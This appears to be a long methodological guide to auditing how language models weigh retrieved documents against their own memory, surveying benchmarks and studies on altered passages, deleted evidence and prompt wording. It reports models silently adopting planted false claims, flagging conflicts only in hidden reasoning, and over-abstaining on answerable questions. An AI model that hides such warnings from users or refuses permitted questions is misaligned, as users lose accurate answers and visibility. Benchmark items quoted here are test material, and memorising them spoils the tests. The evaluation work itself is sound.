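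The six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, adopted the false value less often the further it was from the model's own answer. For example, one document originally gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine, while GPT-4o's answer without the document was 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the document was changed to say that, but went back to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. The follow rate therefore depends partly on how large the changes are, so an auditor who reports it should state their size or, better, report a separate rate for each of several sizes.

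Very small changes can make the new answer hard to distinguish from the original. In another example, Wu and colleagues changed the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya to Sandra Gumulya, which a reader or a scorer could easily take for the same person.

The scale of errors also works only if the original value is right. One printed example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, but real races take more than twelve minutes. The version multiplied by ten, 8:10.45, counts as the "most wrong", yet it is the closest of the printed values to a possible time, and GPT-4o accepted it.

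An auditor doesn't need a true value if she makes two copies of a passage that differ only in an invented value. If the value is a month and the model guesses at random, it will be right about a given copy 1 time in 12, but about both only 1 time in 144. A model that always gives the same month can't get both right. The pair also shows whether a change in the document produces the matching change in the answer, which a single altered document can't show.

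### How the document words the false claim

Even with the same false fact, the wording affects how often a model accepts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, chose a false answer for each, and expressed it in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" or "The capital of France might be London". After each claim, they asked the model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one, and kept only facts that the model had got right without the claim. Their measure is the context-following rate,

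$$\text{CFR} = \frac{C}{C + M}$$

where $C$ counts the cases in which both replies agreed with the claim and $M$ those in which both agreed with the true answer. With cases sorted in the same way, this is one minus the memorization ratio.

Across 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, six ways of phrasing the claim ranked significantly higher than chance: speaking as if to a child, giving a command, using formal language, citing an authority, asking the model to suppose the claim is true, and appealing to emotion. Four ranked significantly lower: counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, hedged claims, and questions. Plain statements were in neither group.

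A low rank doesn't always mean that the model failed to follow the text. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't state that London is the capital, so a model that answers "Paris" has read the sentence correctly. If an auditor uses this wording in an altered document, the document doesn't give a different answer. The appeal to authority ranked high, which is a reason for caution about Xie and colleagues' generated passages, since the one about Néma cites a government website.

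Du and colleagues used templates and put each claim directly before the question, so the same wordings may have less effect deep inside a long document. Still, their results support using plain statements and keeping the wording the same throughout the test set. If one set of documents uses "According to the World Factbook" and another uses "I've heard that", the auditor can't attribute a difference in follow rates to the models or the topics.

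### Deciding whether to accept an edit

An auditor can read a few dozen altered documents in full, but if there are thousands, she has to check a random sample. If she reads $n$ randomly chosen documents and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that the true share of faulty edits is below $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 documents and 1.5% for 200. She should also record how many edits she rejected and why, because the rejected items may differ from the rest, as they did in Faithfulness-QA.

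Take this passage, with the question "In which city was Marie Curie born?" and the memory answer "Warsaw":

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. The city, now Poland's capital, was then under Russian rule, and she studied there in secret before leaving for Paris in 1891. A museum now occupies the Warsaw house where she was born.

A good edit replaces "Warsaw" with "Lublin" in both places and changes "now Poland's capital" to "now in eastern Poland". A bad edit replaces "Warsaw" with "Lima" and changes nothing else.

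| Check | Lublin | Lima |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer differs from the memory answer | Yes | Yes |
| The new answer wasn't already in the passage | Yes | Yes |
| The old answer is gone, along with other names and descriptions that identify it | Yes | No, "now Poland's capital" still points to Warsaw |
| The surrounding facts fit the new answer | Yes, Lublin was also under Russian rule in 1867 | No, Lima has never been in Poland |
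| A reader with only the passage and the question gives the new answer and no other | Yes | Doubtful |
| The passage states the claim plainly, without hedging or added argument | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing else has changed | Yes, apart from the description of the city | Yes |

The Lima version would pass all six of Ju and colleagues' string checks. But if the model answers "Warsaw", the auditor can't tell whether it ignored the passage or inferred which city is now Poland's capital. Nothing in the Lublin version supports "Warsaw", so that answer almost certainly came from memory. As a control, she can make a third copy with "Warszawa", the city's Polish name, and accept either form. If the model gets that one wrong too, the edit itself has probably disrupted the model, and its answer to the Lublin version is weak evidence of whether it relies on its memory over the document.

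## Removing the evidence or swapping the document

A model can pass an alteration test by copying. The Lublin passage mentions Lublin first and Paris later, so a model that repeats the first city it finds will answer "Lublin" whether the question is where Marie Curie was born or where she moved in 1891. To detect this, the auditor removes the birthplace from the passage. A faithful model should then decline to say where she was born, if its instructions allow that.

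Here is how three imaginary models would reply to "In which city was Marie Curie born?"

| Version of the document | Follows the document | Copies the first city | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to give "Lublin" | Lublin | Lublin | Warsaw |
| Birthplace deleted, Paris still named | declines | Paris | Warsaw |
| Birthplace blurred to "a city under Russian rule" | declines | Paris | Warsaw |
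| Unrelated passage about shipping, naming Vienna | declines | Vienna | Warsaw |
| No document | declines | nothing to copy | Warsaw |

The altered document exposes only the model that answers from memory. The copying model fails when the document no longer gives the birthplace. The auditor also has to test the intact document, because a model that declined every question would get the last four rows right.

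### Random documents in place of retrieved ones

The crudest swap replaces the source documents with ones unrelated to the question. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tried this on their own system, which then topped a public leaderboard for paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages for each question and wrote its answer with them as input. When they replaced these passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the system's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with human answers on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 24.42 to 24.20.

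Human judges also saw little difference. In one setting, 40% preferred the answer written with retrieved passages, 33% preferred the one written with random passages, and 27% called it a tie. In a setting that allowed more varied wording, 37% preferred the answer written with random passages and 31% the one written with retrieved passages. The vocabulary barely changed either. When the model was given the retrieved passages, 34.4% of the nouns and numbers in its answers also appeared in those passages, leaving out words from the question. When it was given random passages instead, 31.7% still appeared in the retrieved passages, although the model had not been given them.

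Krishna and colleagues suspected two causes. At least 81% of the test questions they sampled had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could often repeat what it had learned there. The human answers also shared little wording with the retrieved passages, so using them would rarely have helped the model in training.

The ROUGE-L result would be weak on its own. On the same data, repeating the question five times scored 20.0 and the longest human answers scored 21.2, both below the system's 24.4. A measure on which the system outscores people may well miss the loss of the documents, but the human votes make the finding credible. The system had 486 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its numbers are out of date. The control experiment is still worth running because it needs no edits or labels. However, it couldn't test abstention because the system had no way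 to decline to answer.

### One question, with and without the evidence

PFaithBench, the abstention benchmark that *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* introduced in October 2026, asks each question twice, once with a sufficient document and once with an insufficient copy. Its 3,344 pairs come in four subsets:

- *Multi-hop*: 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA that need facts from at least two passages. The researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one.
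- *Single-hop*: 762 questions from SQuAD, each with its answer in a single passage. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the passage to delete or blur the answer.
- *Original*: 791 questions from a dataset called ConFiQA with true passages, which the same model rewrote in the same way.
- *Counterfactual*: the same 791 questions with passages that give a false answer, again with a rewritten copy that gives none.

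In one single-hop pair, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient copy is identical except that it stops after "compulsory education". A model that answers "1852" when given the insufficient copy has almost certainly recalled the date.

Two postgraduate students read the rewritten passages and kept only those that no longer contained enough evidence to answer. They kept 762 of 1,000 single-hop items and 791 of 1,000 from ConFiQA, so more than one rewrite in five failed, though the paper presents these rates as proof that the method works. It reports no rejections for the multi-hop subset. If the students hadn't checked, a faithful model would have answered from the remaining evidence, and the benchmark would have counted up to 24% of its single-hop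 replies as errors. An auditor who uses a language model to delete evidence therefore needs a person to read the results.

A judge model labels each reply as correct ($C$), wrong ($W$) or "I don't know" ($IDK$). Let $y^+$ be the reply to the sufficient document and $y^-$ the reply to the insufficient one. *Over-answering* means answering without the evidence, and *over-abstention* means declining when the evidence is there:

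$$\text{OverAns} = P(y^- \in \{C, W\}), \qquad \text{OverAbs} = P(y^+ = IDK)$$

*Leakage* is the part of over-answering in which the model gives the right answer without the evidence:

$$\text{Leakage} = P(y^- = C)$$

Two further scores look at both replies together. *Decision faithfulness accuracy* (DFAcc) is the share of questions on which the model answers with the sufficient document and declines with the insufficient one. *Strict faithfulness accuracy* (SFAcc) also requires the answer to be correct:

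$$\text{DFAcc} = P(y^+ \in \{C, W\},\ y^- = IDK)$$

$$\text{SFAcc} = P(y^+ = C,\ y^- = IDK)$$

A model that always answers never over-abstains, and one that always declines never over-answers, but both score zero on DFAcc. Zero isn't the chance level, though. A model that ignored the document and answered at random with probability $p$ would get $p(1-p)$, which is 25% when $p$ is one half. DFAcc also relates to the two error rates by

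$$\text{DFAcc} = 1 - \text{OverAns} - \text{OverAbs} + R$$

where $R$ is the share of questions on which the model gets it exactly backwards, declining with the evidence and answering without it.

*MuSiQue* (2021) used pair scoring before PFaithBench, scoring models on answerable questions together with nearly identical unanswerable versions. A model limited to a single paragraph shouldn't be able to answer questions that need several. It scored 35.7 on the answerable questions alone, but only 2.3 on the pairs.

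### How often models answer anyway

The PFaithBench researchers ran 27 open-weight models, 12 of them in two modes, which makes 39 configurations. The prompt told every model to use only the document and to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't sufficient. The paper counts 35 of the 39 as leaning towards over-answering, although its own table of averages gives 34. These are the averages over the four subsets for some of them, in percent:

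| Model | OverAns | OverAbs | DFAcc | SFAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 60.7 | 49.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.8 | 39.1 | 23.3 | 5.8 |

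Qwen3.6-27B with thinking on and Olmo-3-7B have the same DFAcc for opposite reasons. Qwen answers more than half the questions it should decline, while Olmo declines nearly half of those it should answer. Reporting only DFAcc would hide this difference, and a law firm might well prefer one fault to the other. Llama-3.2-1B does no better than the coin-flipping model, and by the formula above, it got about 11% of the questions exactly backwards.

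Thinking mode makes a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In Qwen3.6-27B, it doubled over-answering, while accuracy on the sufficient documents rose only from 78.5% to 81.4%. Thinking increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested in both modes. The clear exception is Qwen3.5-9B, which had the best pair scores of all 39 configurations with thinking on, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't have to cause over-answering. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so this isn't quite a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

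The researchers suggest that training which rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a mistake encourages models to attempt every question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Another possibility is that longer reasoning gets more out of the remaining evidence. Qwen3.6-27B's over-answering rose most on the multi-hop subset, from 41.3% to 79.1%, where at least one supporting passage remains. PFaithBench's training experiments, which varied the mix of answerable and unanswerable examples, show how easily training can push a model towards either fault.

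None of these models is a large commercial system, and some of those may do the opposite. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was good at declining but also declined questions it had enough information to answer. Model size may also matter. *Sufficient Context* (2024), as cited in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), found that small models decline or make mistakes even when the document is sufficient, whereas large models answer even when it isn't.

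### Right answers without evidence

Among the models PFaithBench tests, leakage tends to grow with size within a family, and the paper concludes that larger models are more likely to rely on internal knowledge when the document is insufficient. That may be true, but larger models can also answer more questions from memory. If one model can answer 20% of the questions from memory and another can answer 60%, and each gives half of those answers when it should decline, their leakage is 10% and 30%, although both are equally likely to use an answer they remember. PFaithBench doesn't report what each model can answer without a document. An auditor who has run the no-document probe can compare models more fairly by calculating each model's leakage over only the questions it answered correctly in that probe.

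The benchmark also misses some answers that models give from memory. In the counterfactual subset, it counts as correct the false answer that the document gave before it was rewritten. One document gave Catalan as the singer Camila Cabello's native language. After the rewrite removed that sentence, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish", which the benchmark scores as a wrong answer rather than as leakage. When the researchers trained a smaller Llama model until it answered almost everything, its leakage was 30.0% on the original subset and 1.8% on the counterfactual one, although the questions were the same.

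This lowers the published averages. The Llama family's leakage is 14.7% over all four subsets, but if the counterfactual subset added almost nothing, the average over the other three would be close to 20%. Even so, leakage can't account for all of the 36.4% over-answering in that family, because many of the answers models gave without evidence were wrong.

The purpose of the test determines how much a right answer without evidence should count against a model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the evidence for some claims and did not treat verdicts on them as clear errors, because the model might have reached them from memory. If an auditor has told the model to use only the document, an answer without evidence is a failure whether or not it is true. She should still count true and false answers separately, because a true answer suggests that the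 model relied on memory, while a false one may be a guess, an outdated memory or a name copied from the passage.

### Deleting the evidence

Deleting a sentence also shortens the document, which can change the answer even if the sentence was irrelevant. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026), a study of what is lost when software shortens long documents, controls for this by comparing two edited copies. One is missing a sentence that supports the answer, and the other is missing a sentence of exactly the same length, from the same paragraph, that doesn't. If the answer changes on 30% of the questions with the first copy and 10% with the second, only the 20-point difference is due to removing the evidence.

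The answer often doesn't change. In Lei and Liu's development data, it was the same after both cuts in 63% to 78% of pairs. The model may have had the answer in memory, and the fact may also have appeared elsewhere in the document, because the sentences annotators marked as supporting the answer aren't always the only ones that do. On MuSiQue's unanswerable documents, where the fact is less likely to remain, the models still gave the same correct answer to 18% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full document.

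An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the deleted sentence had no effect on the model. Lei and Liu take the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, and compare those for the original document, $z_O$, with those for the shortened one, $z_X$, by

$$\text{SELD} = 1 - \rho(z_O, z_X)$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Among pairs with unchanged answers, this number was higher for the cut that removed evidence in 82.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The drop in the probability of the original answer, which is close to what the attribution methods in Trinh and colleagues' study measure, managed only 53.9%. So the evidence had left a trace, mostly among the answers that the model didn't give. An auditor needs access to the model's full set of token scores to see it, which companies that host models may not offer.

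### Blurring it

Blurring replaces the answer with something vaguer and mostly preserves the passage's length and flow, but it can leave clues to the answer. The blurred passage about Camila Cabello still says she was born in Havana, and Llama-3.3-70B's written reasoning went from Havana to Cuba to Spanish. The paper presents this as the model falling back on internal knowledge. The model did need to know that Cubans speak Spanish, but it got her birthplace from the document, and a person might have made the same inference.

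The rewriting prompt instructs the model to leave alone any sentence that doesn't mention the old answer, so such leftovers are likely. "Born in Havana" doesn't contain the word "Spanish", so it stays. An auditor who blurs "Warsaw" to "a city" in the Curie passage but leaves "now Poland's capital" makes the same mistake. She should ask readers who know the subject whether the blurred passage answers the question, and also ask for their best guess at the answer. If they keep guessing right, she has to remove more or drop the item.

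How much a model reacts can also depend on which piece of information is removed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites earlier work that found this in models that check claims against evidence. A test that removes only dates may therefore not predict how a model reacts when a condition or an exception is missing.

### Swapping in another document

Swapping the document avoids broken sentences and lets the auditor choose a replacement of the right length. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives the model five passages in every condition, so the number of passages doesn't fall when the evidence is missing. The main decision is how closely the replacement should resemble the original. A passage on an entirely different subject is easy to recognize as useless, so a model that declines to answer when given one may still answer from a passage that is on the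 right subject but lacks the answer.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) found a difference of this kind in a task where models had to judge whether the evidence was complete enough to support a negative conclusion. With a plain prompt, a Qwen model drew the negative conclusion from both documents in 56.6% of pairs when one document was complete and the other partial, but in only 14.6% when the second document covered the wrong scope instead.

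A passage on the right subject, by contrast, may still contain the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined sets of retrieved passages that included none of the ones annotators had marked as relevant. A judge model found at least part of the answer in 28% of these sets from the weakest search method and 72% of those from the strongest. An auditor who uses the next-best search result as the "insufficient" document will often pick one with enough information to answer the question.

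A related problem is that when a question needs several passages, a model may still be able to answer it after one is removed or replaced. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed two supporting passages, first separately and then together. Removing both hurt the answers far more than removing either one, so the remaining passage must often have been enough, perhaps with help from the model's memory. PFaithBench's multi-hop subset replaces only one supporting passage, and it has the highest over-answering rate of the four subsets in 35 of the 39 configurations. Some of those answers may rest on the passage that was left in.

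### Leaving the document out

Asking the question with no document takes the least work, and the auditor has already done it for the probe. But it's a poor way to measure abstention, because a model can learn to decline whenever the document is empty. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the document was empty or random. It did so for 100% of empty documents but only 27.69% of random ones. A second version, also trained on altered documents, did so for 99.34% of random ones, a difference that a test using only empty documents would have missed.

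In other models the difference is reversed. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) uses 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record doesn't contain. Four commercial and open models answered between 31.5% and 100% of them with no record, between 9.3% and 30.2% with the full record, and between 0.6% and 11.7% with only the last visit. All four answered more of these questions with the full record than with the last visit alone, so the length of the document affects how often they answer even when it doesn't contain the answer.

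On multiple-choice tests, a model without a document can also do well by knowing the subject or ruling out options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) found that accuracy on RACE, a set of reading questions, fell by only 43% of its original value without the passages. The same study deleted the right options from another set of questions and found that adding a "none" option made every model decline to answer more often. Ten of the eleven models also declined more questions they could have answered. Abstention rates from tests with and without such an option therefore aren't comparable.

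An auditor can also make more than two versions of each document, adding evidence in steps. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses four versions. The first two contain too little evidence, the third contains just enough, and the fourth adds extra material. The model passes a question only if it declines to answer from the first two and answers from the other two. If it starts answering one step too early, the auditor can see which piece of evidence was missing when it answered.

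## Telling the model which source should win

Once the documents are ready, the auditor has to decide which answer counts as right and tell the model what she wants. Take the altered passage that moves Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Lublin. The same answer can be a success or a failure, depending on the instruction:

| Instruction | "Lublin" | "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passage | success | failure |
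| Use the passage and your own knowledge, and give the answer you believe | failure | success |
| Use the passage to answer the question | unclear | unclear |

The third instruction, a common one, leaves the choice to the model. Wu and colleagues based the standard prompt in ClashEval on templates from two popular programming libraries, and it contains little more than a request to use the retrieved text.

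### Faithful or correct

Benchmarks differ in which answer they credit. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests models on documents that lack the answer, contradict themselves, or state a falsehood, such as the subtitle's example of a moon made of marshmallows. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes *FaithEval*, a model earns credit for replying "unknown" when the answer is missing, reporting the conflict when the document contradicts itself, and following the false premise when the document states a falsehood.

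Wu and colleagues count following a false passage as an error. They use "context bias" for a wrong answer when the passage is false and the model's memory is right, and "prior bias" for a wrong answer when the passage is right and the memory is wrong. They measure both because a model that ignored every document could get a perfect score if it were tested only on false passages.

Faithfulness is the better standard when the document settles the question. A lawyer who asks for the notice period in a contract wants the figure in that contract, even if it's unusual or unlawful, not one the model learned from other contracts. The same applies to questions about a patient's record, a company's refund policy, or news from after the model's training. Ming and colleagues also argue that unsupported answers erode users' trust. If a faithful answer is wrong, the user can at least trace the mistake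 to the document.

Correctness is the better standard when the document is only evidence, and perhaps poor evidence, because a summary can be faithful to its source and still give bad advice. Wu and colleagues cite Google's AI summaries of 2024, which included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had fetched erroneous or satirical pages.

For someone who only wants true answers, the choice depends on how often the documents are wrong. Suppose that a document is right with probability $d$ and the model's memory with probability $m$, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it's the document is

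$$\frac{d(1-m)}{d(1-m) + m(1-d)}$$

which is more than half whenever $d$ is greater than $m$. With $d = 0.95$ and $m = 0.8$, it is 83%. In a test set where half the passages are false, $d$ drops to 0.5 and the chance drops to 20%. A model that sensibly prefers documents in everyday use will therefore look gullible on such a test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset has more errors than usual, and that its rates don't describe ordinary use.

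### When an instruction to check the passage backfires

A developer who worries about false documents might tell the model to check them. Lai and Huang built FutureBench to test the effect of this instruction. It contains 3,629 questions about dated news events, of which 1,827 cover January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training cutoffs, and 1,802 cover November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

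For each question, a language model wrote three passages of similar length. One is true, one supports a planted false answer, and one doesn't contain enough information to answer. Lai and Huang tested six models, the newest from late 2025, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was available only for the later events. Their main prompts differ in whether they ask for a check and in which source should win:

- *Baseline* asks for no check. If the passage contradicts the model's knowledge, the model should give the answer it believes.
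- *Passage-first* also asks for no check, but the model should prefer the passage.
- *Verify* tells the model to check that the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent, and then to use it as the main basis for the answer or decline.
- *Soft* tells the model to weigh both sources and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong.
- *Adversarial-Aware* warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading, and tells the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict.

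These are the results on events before the cutoff, in percent. The figures for Adversarial-Aware combine the published rates for questions the models could and couldn't answer unaided.

| Model | Planted answer, Baseline | Planted answer, Verify | Planted answer, Adversarial-Aware | Right answer from true passage, Baseline | Right answer from true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 25 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
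| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 22 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 53 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 64 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 66 | 84.2 | 65.8 |

Verify made all five models more likely to give the planted answer. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra, both without a passage and under Baseline with the false passage. Under Verify, with the same false passage, it gave the planted answer, Julian Castro. GPT-5.1 switched to the planted answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly under Baseline. The check offers little protection because a fluent false passage can be sufficient, relevant and consistent.

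Whether this is a failure again depends on the standard. Lai and Huang score every answer against the facts, even when the prompt gives the passage priority. An auditor who wanted a faithful model could read o4-mini's rise from 33.9% to 87.0% as the model following the Verify instruction. But a developer who added a verification step would get more false answers, when they presumably hoped for fewer.

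The results with true passages are harder to defend. When GPT-5.1 lost a correct answer under Verify, it almost always did so by declining to answer (536 of 550 cases). On 186 questions that it had answered correctly under Baseline with both passages, it accepted the false passage under Verify and declined to answer from the true one. Some of these refusals may be legitimate, because the automatic checks confirmed only that the right answer appeared somewhere in the true passage, not that the passage supported it. Baseline lets a model answer from memory when the passage doesn't support the answer, while Verify tells it to decline.

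The Adversarial-Aware prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the answers that were right under Baseline but became the planted answer under Verify, depending on the model. With true passages, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of Baseline. However, the prompt tells the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge is probably wrong, so it could lead the model to reject documents meant to correct outdated knowledge, such as a report of the 2026 World Cup final.

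The pattern was different for events after the cutoff, where the models had few right answers to lose. Verify lowered the rate of planted answers for Claude 3.7 (from 71.6% to 60.9%), Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, and made little difference to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Only o4-mini gave the planted answer more often (from 80.5% to 94.2%). The improvements came almost entirely from models declining to answer. Of the 247 questions on which Claude stopped giving the planted answer, it declined 243 and answered four correctly. It also declined 290 questions that it had answered correctly from true passages under Baseline.

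To separate the effect of checking from that of priority, Lai and Huang ran four prompts on the 902 most recent questions. These are the shares of planted answers, in percent:

| Model | Soft | Baseline | Passage-first | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.0 | 82.3 | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.5 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 90.7 | 96.7 | 79.2 |
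| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 92.2 |

Giving the passage priority raised the rate in every model, and moving from Passage-first to Verify lowered it again. For o4-mini, the increase was much larger than the decrease, so the rate under Verify was still well above Baseline. For Llama 4 Maverick, the decrease was larger, and the rate fell below Baseline.

The check may not have caused the second change, however. If the passage is insufficient, Passage-first tells the model to use its own knowledge, whereas Verify tells it to decline. Lai and Huang caution that their prompts differ in wording as well as in the two features they wanted to compare. Adversarial-Aware also did less for recent events, since a warning to trust its own knowledge can't help a model much when it has no knowledge of the events. In that test, which they ran only on o4-mini, the share of planted answers fell to 75.2%,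 and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

### Asking for two answers

The auditor can ask for both answers instead of making the model choose. In DisentQA, Neeman and colleagues trained T5 models to give a labeled answer from the document and then a labeled answer from memory. The training data included normal, altered, empty and random documents. The document answer changed to match each version ("unanswerable" for empty and random documents), but the memory answer was always the original answer in the dataset.

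On altered documents, the largest model's first answer was right 84.91% of the time, compared with 66.81% for a model trained only on normal documents. Adding a second answer didn't cause this improvement, because a model trained on the same data to give only one answer scored 84.98%. But the second answer provided more information without noticeably reducing the first answer's accuracy. When the passage named John Locke as the sculptor of the Pietà, the model gave Locke as the document answer and Michelangelo as the memory answer.

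The model gave two different answers on most altered documents only when it was trained on all four kinds of document. With that training, it gave the same answer twice on 18.46% of altered documents. This rose to 92.45% when the empty and random documents were left out of training, and to 99.71% when the altered ones were left out. Labelling two answers separately therefore does not prove that they come from two sources.

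Even in the best model, the second answer depended partly on the document. It matched the original answer for 31.14% of questions when the document was empty and 44.69% when it was altered. If the second answer had come from memory alone, the rates should have been about the same. Neeman and colleagues suspect that the model picks up hints from the rest of the altered passage, which still describes the original person or place. In one example, the question was who "the guy" on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* is. The supposed memory answer was Scott Disick with the original passage and Kanye West with the altered one.

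In this experiment, the model's memory also includes what it learned in the extra training. On altered documents, accuracy fell from 44.69% to 12.72% when the researchers counted only questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the training set, so many of the correct answers may have been ones the model had recently seen. An auditor who asks for two answers, whether through training or just in the prompt, should compare the second answer with the one from the no-document probe. If the two often differ, she can't treat the second answer as the model's memory.

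### Whether the model mentions the conflict

A model that picks one answer can still warn the user that its sources disagree. A warning such as "The passage gives Lublin, but I believe she was born in Warsaw" is useful under either standard. Luo and colleagues tested how often five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, gave such warnings without being asked.

In the first part, the models read a false document, answered a multiple-choice question, and justified the choice in two to four sentences. Another language model judged that only about a third of the justifications pointed out a conflict with the document's main claim. The models mostly chose the document's answer, except on questions from FaithEval, whose falsehoods are easier to spot.

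Luo and colleagues distinguish *silent adoption*, in which the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict, from *flagged adoption*, in which it mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. They treat both as failures, and silent adoption was more common. If the model had been told to follow the document, flagged adoption would arguably be the best reply.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models flagged the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Many chat products hide that reasoning, so the user wouldn't see a warning that appeared only there. Claude flagged conflicts more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

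Asking a model for an explanation doesn't necessarily make it mention the conflict either. Lai and Huang took 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage and under Baseline but wrongly under Verify. They asked it to state its prior knowledge, compare that with the passage, and then answer. It gave the planted answer again in 27 cases, and its responses didn't mention its earlier answer or a conflict.

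In the second part of their study, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the false document in a task. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a patient with a stab wound to the chest. The low-stakes request was to use it in personal study notes, and the high-stakes request was to update an emergency department's protocol. The judge recorded whether the model did the task and whether it flagged the conflict. If the model did the task, the judge also recorded whether it corrected the claim, made clear which statements came from the document, and let the reader check them. If the model refused, the judge recorded whether it offered an alternative.

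GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Only these two complied less when the stakes were high. All five models flagged fewer conflicts as the documents became more plausible, from nearly every response for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible, whose errors users are least likely to catch themselves. But the same five models had rated the plausibility, so the result may partly show that models flag fewer conflicts in documents they rate as believable.

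The models also occasionally reported conflicts in true documents. An auditor who measures disclosure should therefore run the unedited documents too, because otherwise a model that objects to everything would score well. Luo and colleagues gave no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request), so their results describe default behaviour and don't show how much a direct request to report conflicts would help.

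### Choosing the wording for an audit

In a faithfulness audit, the instruction should tell the model to answer from the document, even if the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, and should specify what to reply if the document doesn't contain the answer. Otherwise a model that answers from memory hasn't broken any instruction.

The wording also determines how to read the results. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one claim in a passage and tested fifteen systems under two instructions. *Strict* tells the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even when they seem mistaken, and *Soft* lets it override them with its own knowledge. GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer about 20% of the time under Strict and 8% under Soft on trivia questions it had answered correctly unaided.

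Zhou and colleagues count that 20% as harm. In a test of faithfulness, the same figure would mean that the model followed the document only a fifth of the time, despite clear instructions to do so. Faulty edits can't explain most of these failures, since 91.5% of a sample of the trivia edits passed every human check. FutureBench's rates are far higher, perhaps because its false passages are mostly whole accounts written around the planted answer rather than existing texts with one claim changed.

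Stating the priority doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related conflict between stored notes about a user and a set of written procedures. When the prompt gave the procedures "absolute and total precedence", GPT-OSS followed them in 97% to 100% of cases across three kinds of conflict, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate on factual conflicts fell from 52% to 41%.

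*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B. Instructing the model to use only its own knowledge raised its score for resisting false claims from 0.453 to 0.565 but left its acceptance of correct outside information unchanged, even though following the instruction literally would have meant ignoring that information too.

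The instruction, like the question, should stay identical across the intact, altered and evidence-removed documents, and for every model the auditor compares. Light rewording may do little harm. When Zhou and colleagues paraphrased their Strict and Soft instructions, the gap between the two shifted by at most 1.6 percentage points in the two models they checked. But changing which source the instruction favored moved the average rate of planted answers by 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the dataset. The edited claim should also stay in the same part of the passage, because under Strict these two models gave the planted answer about 10 points more often when the claim was at the end of the passage than when it was in the middle.

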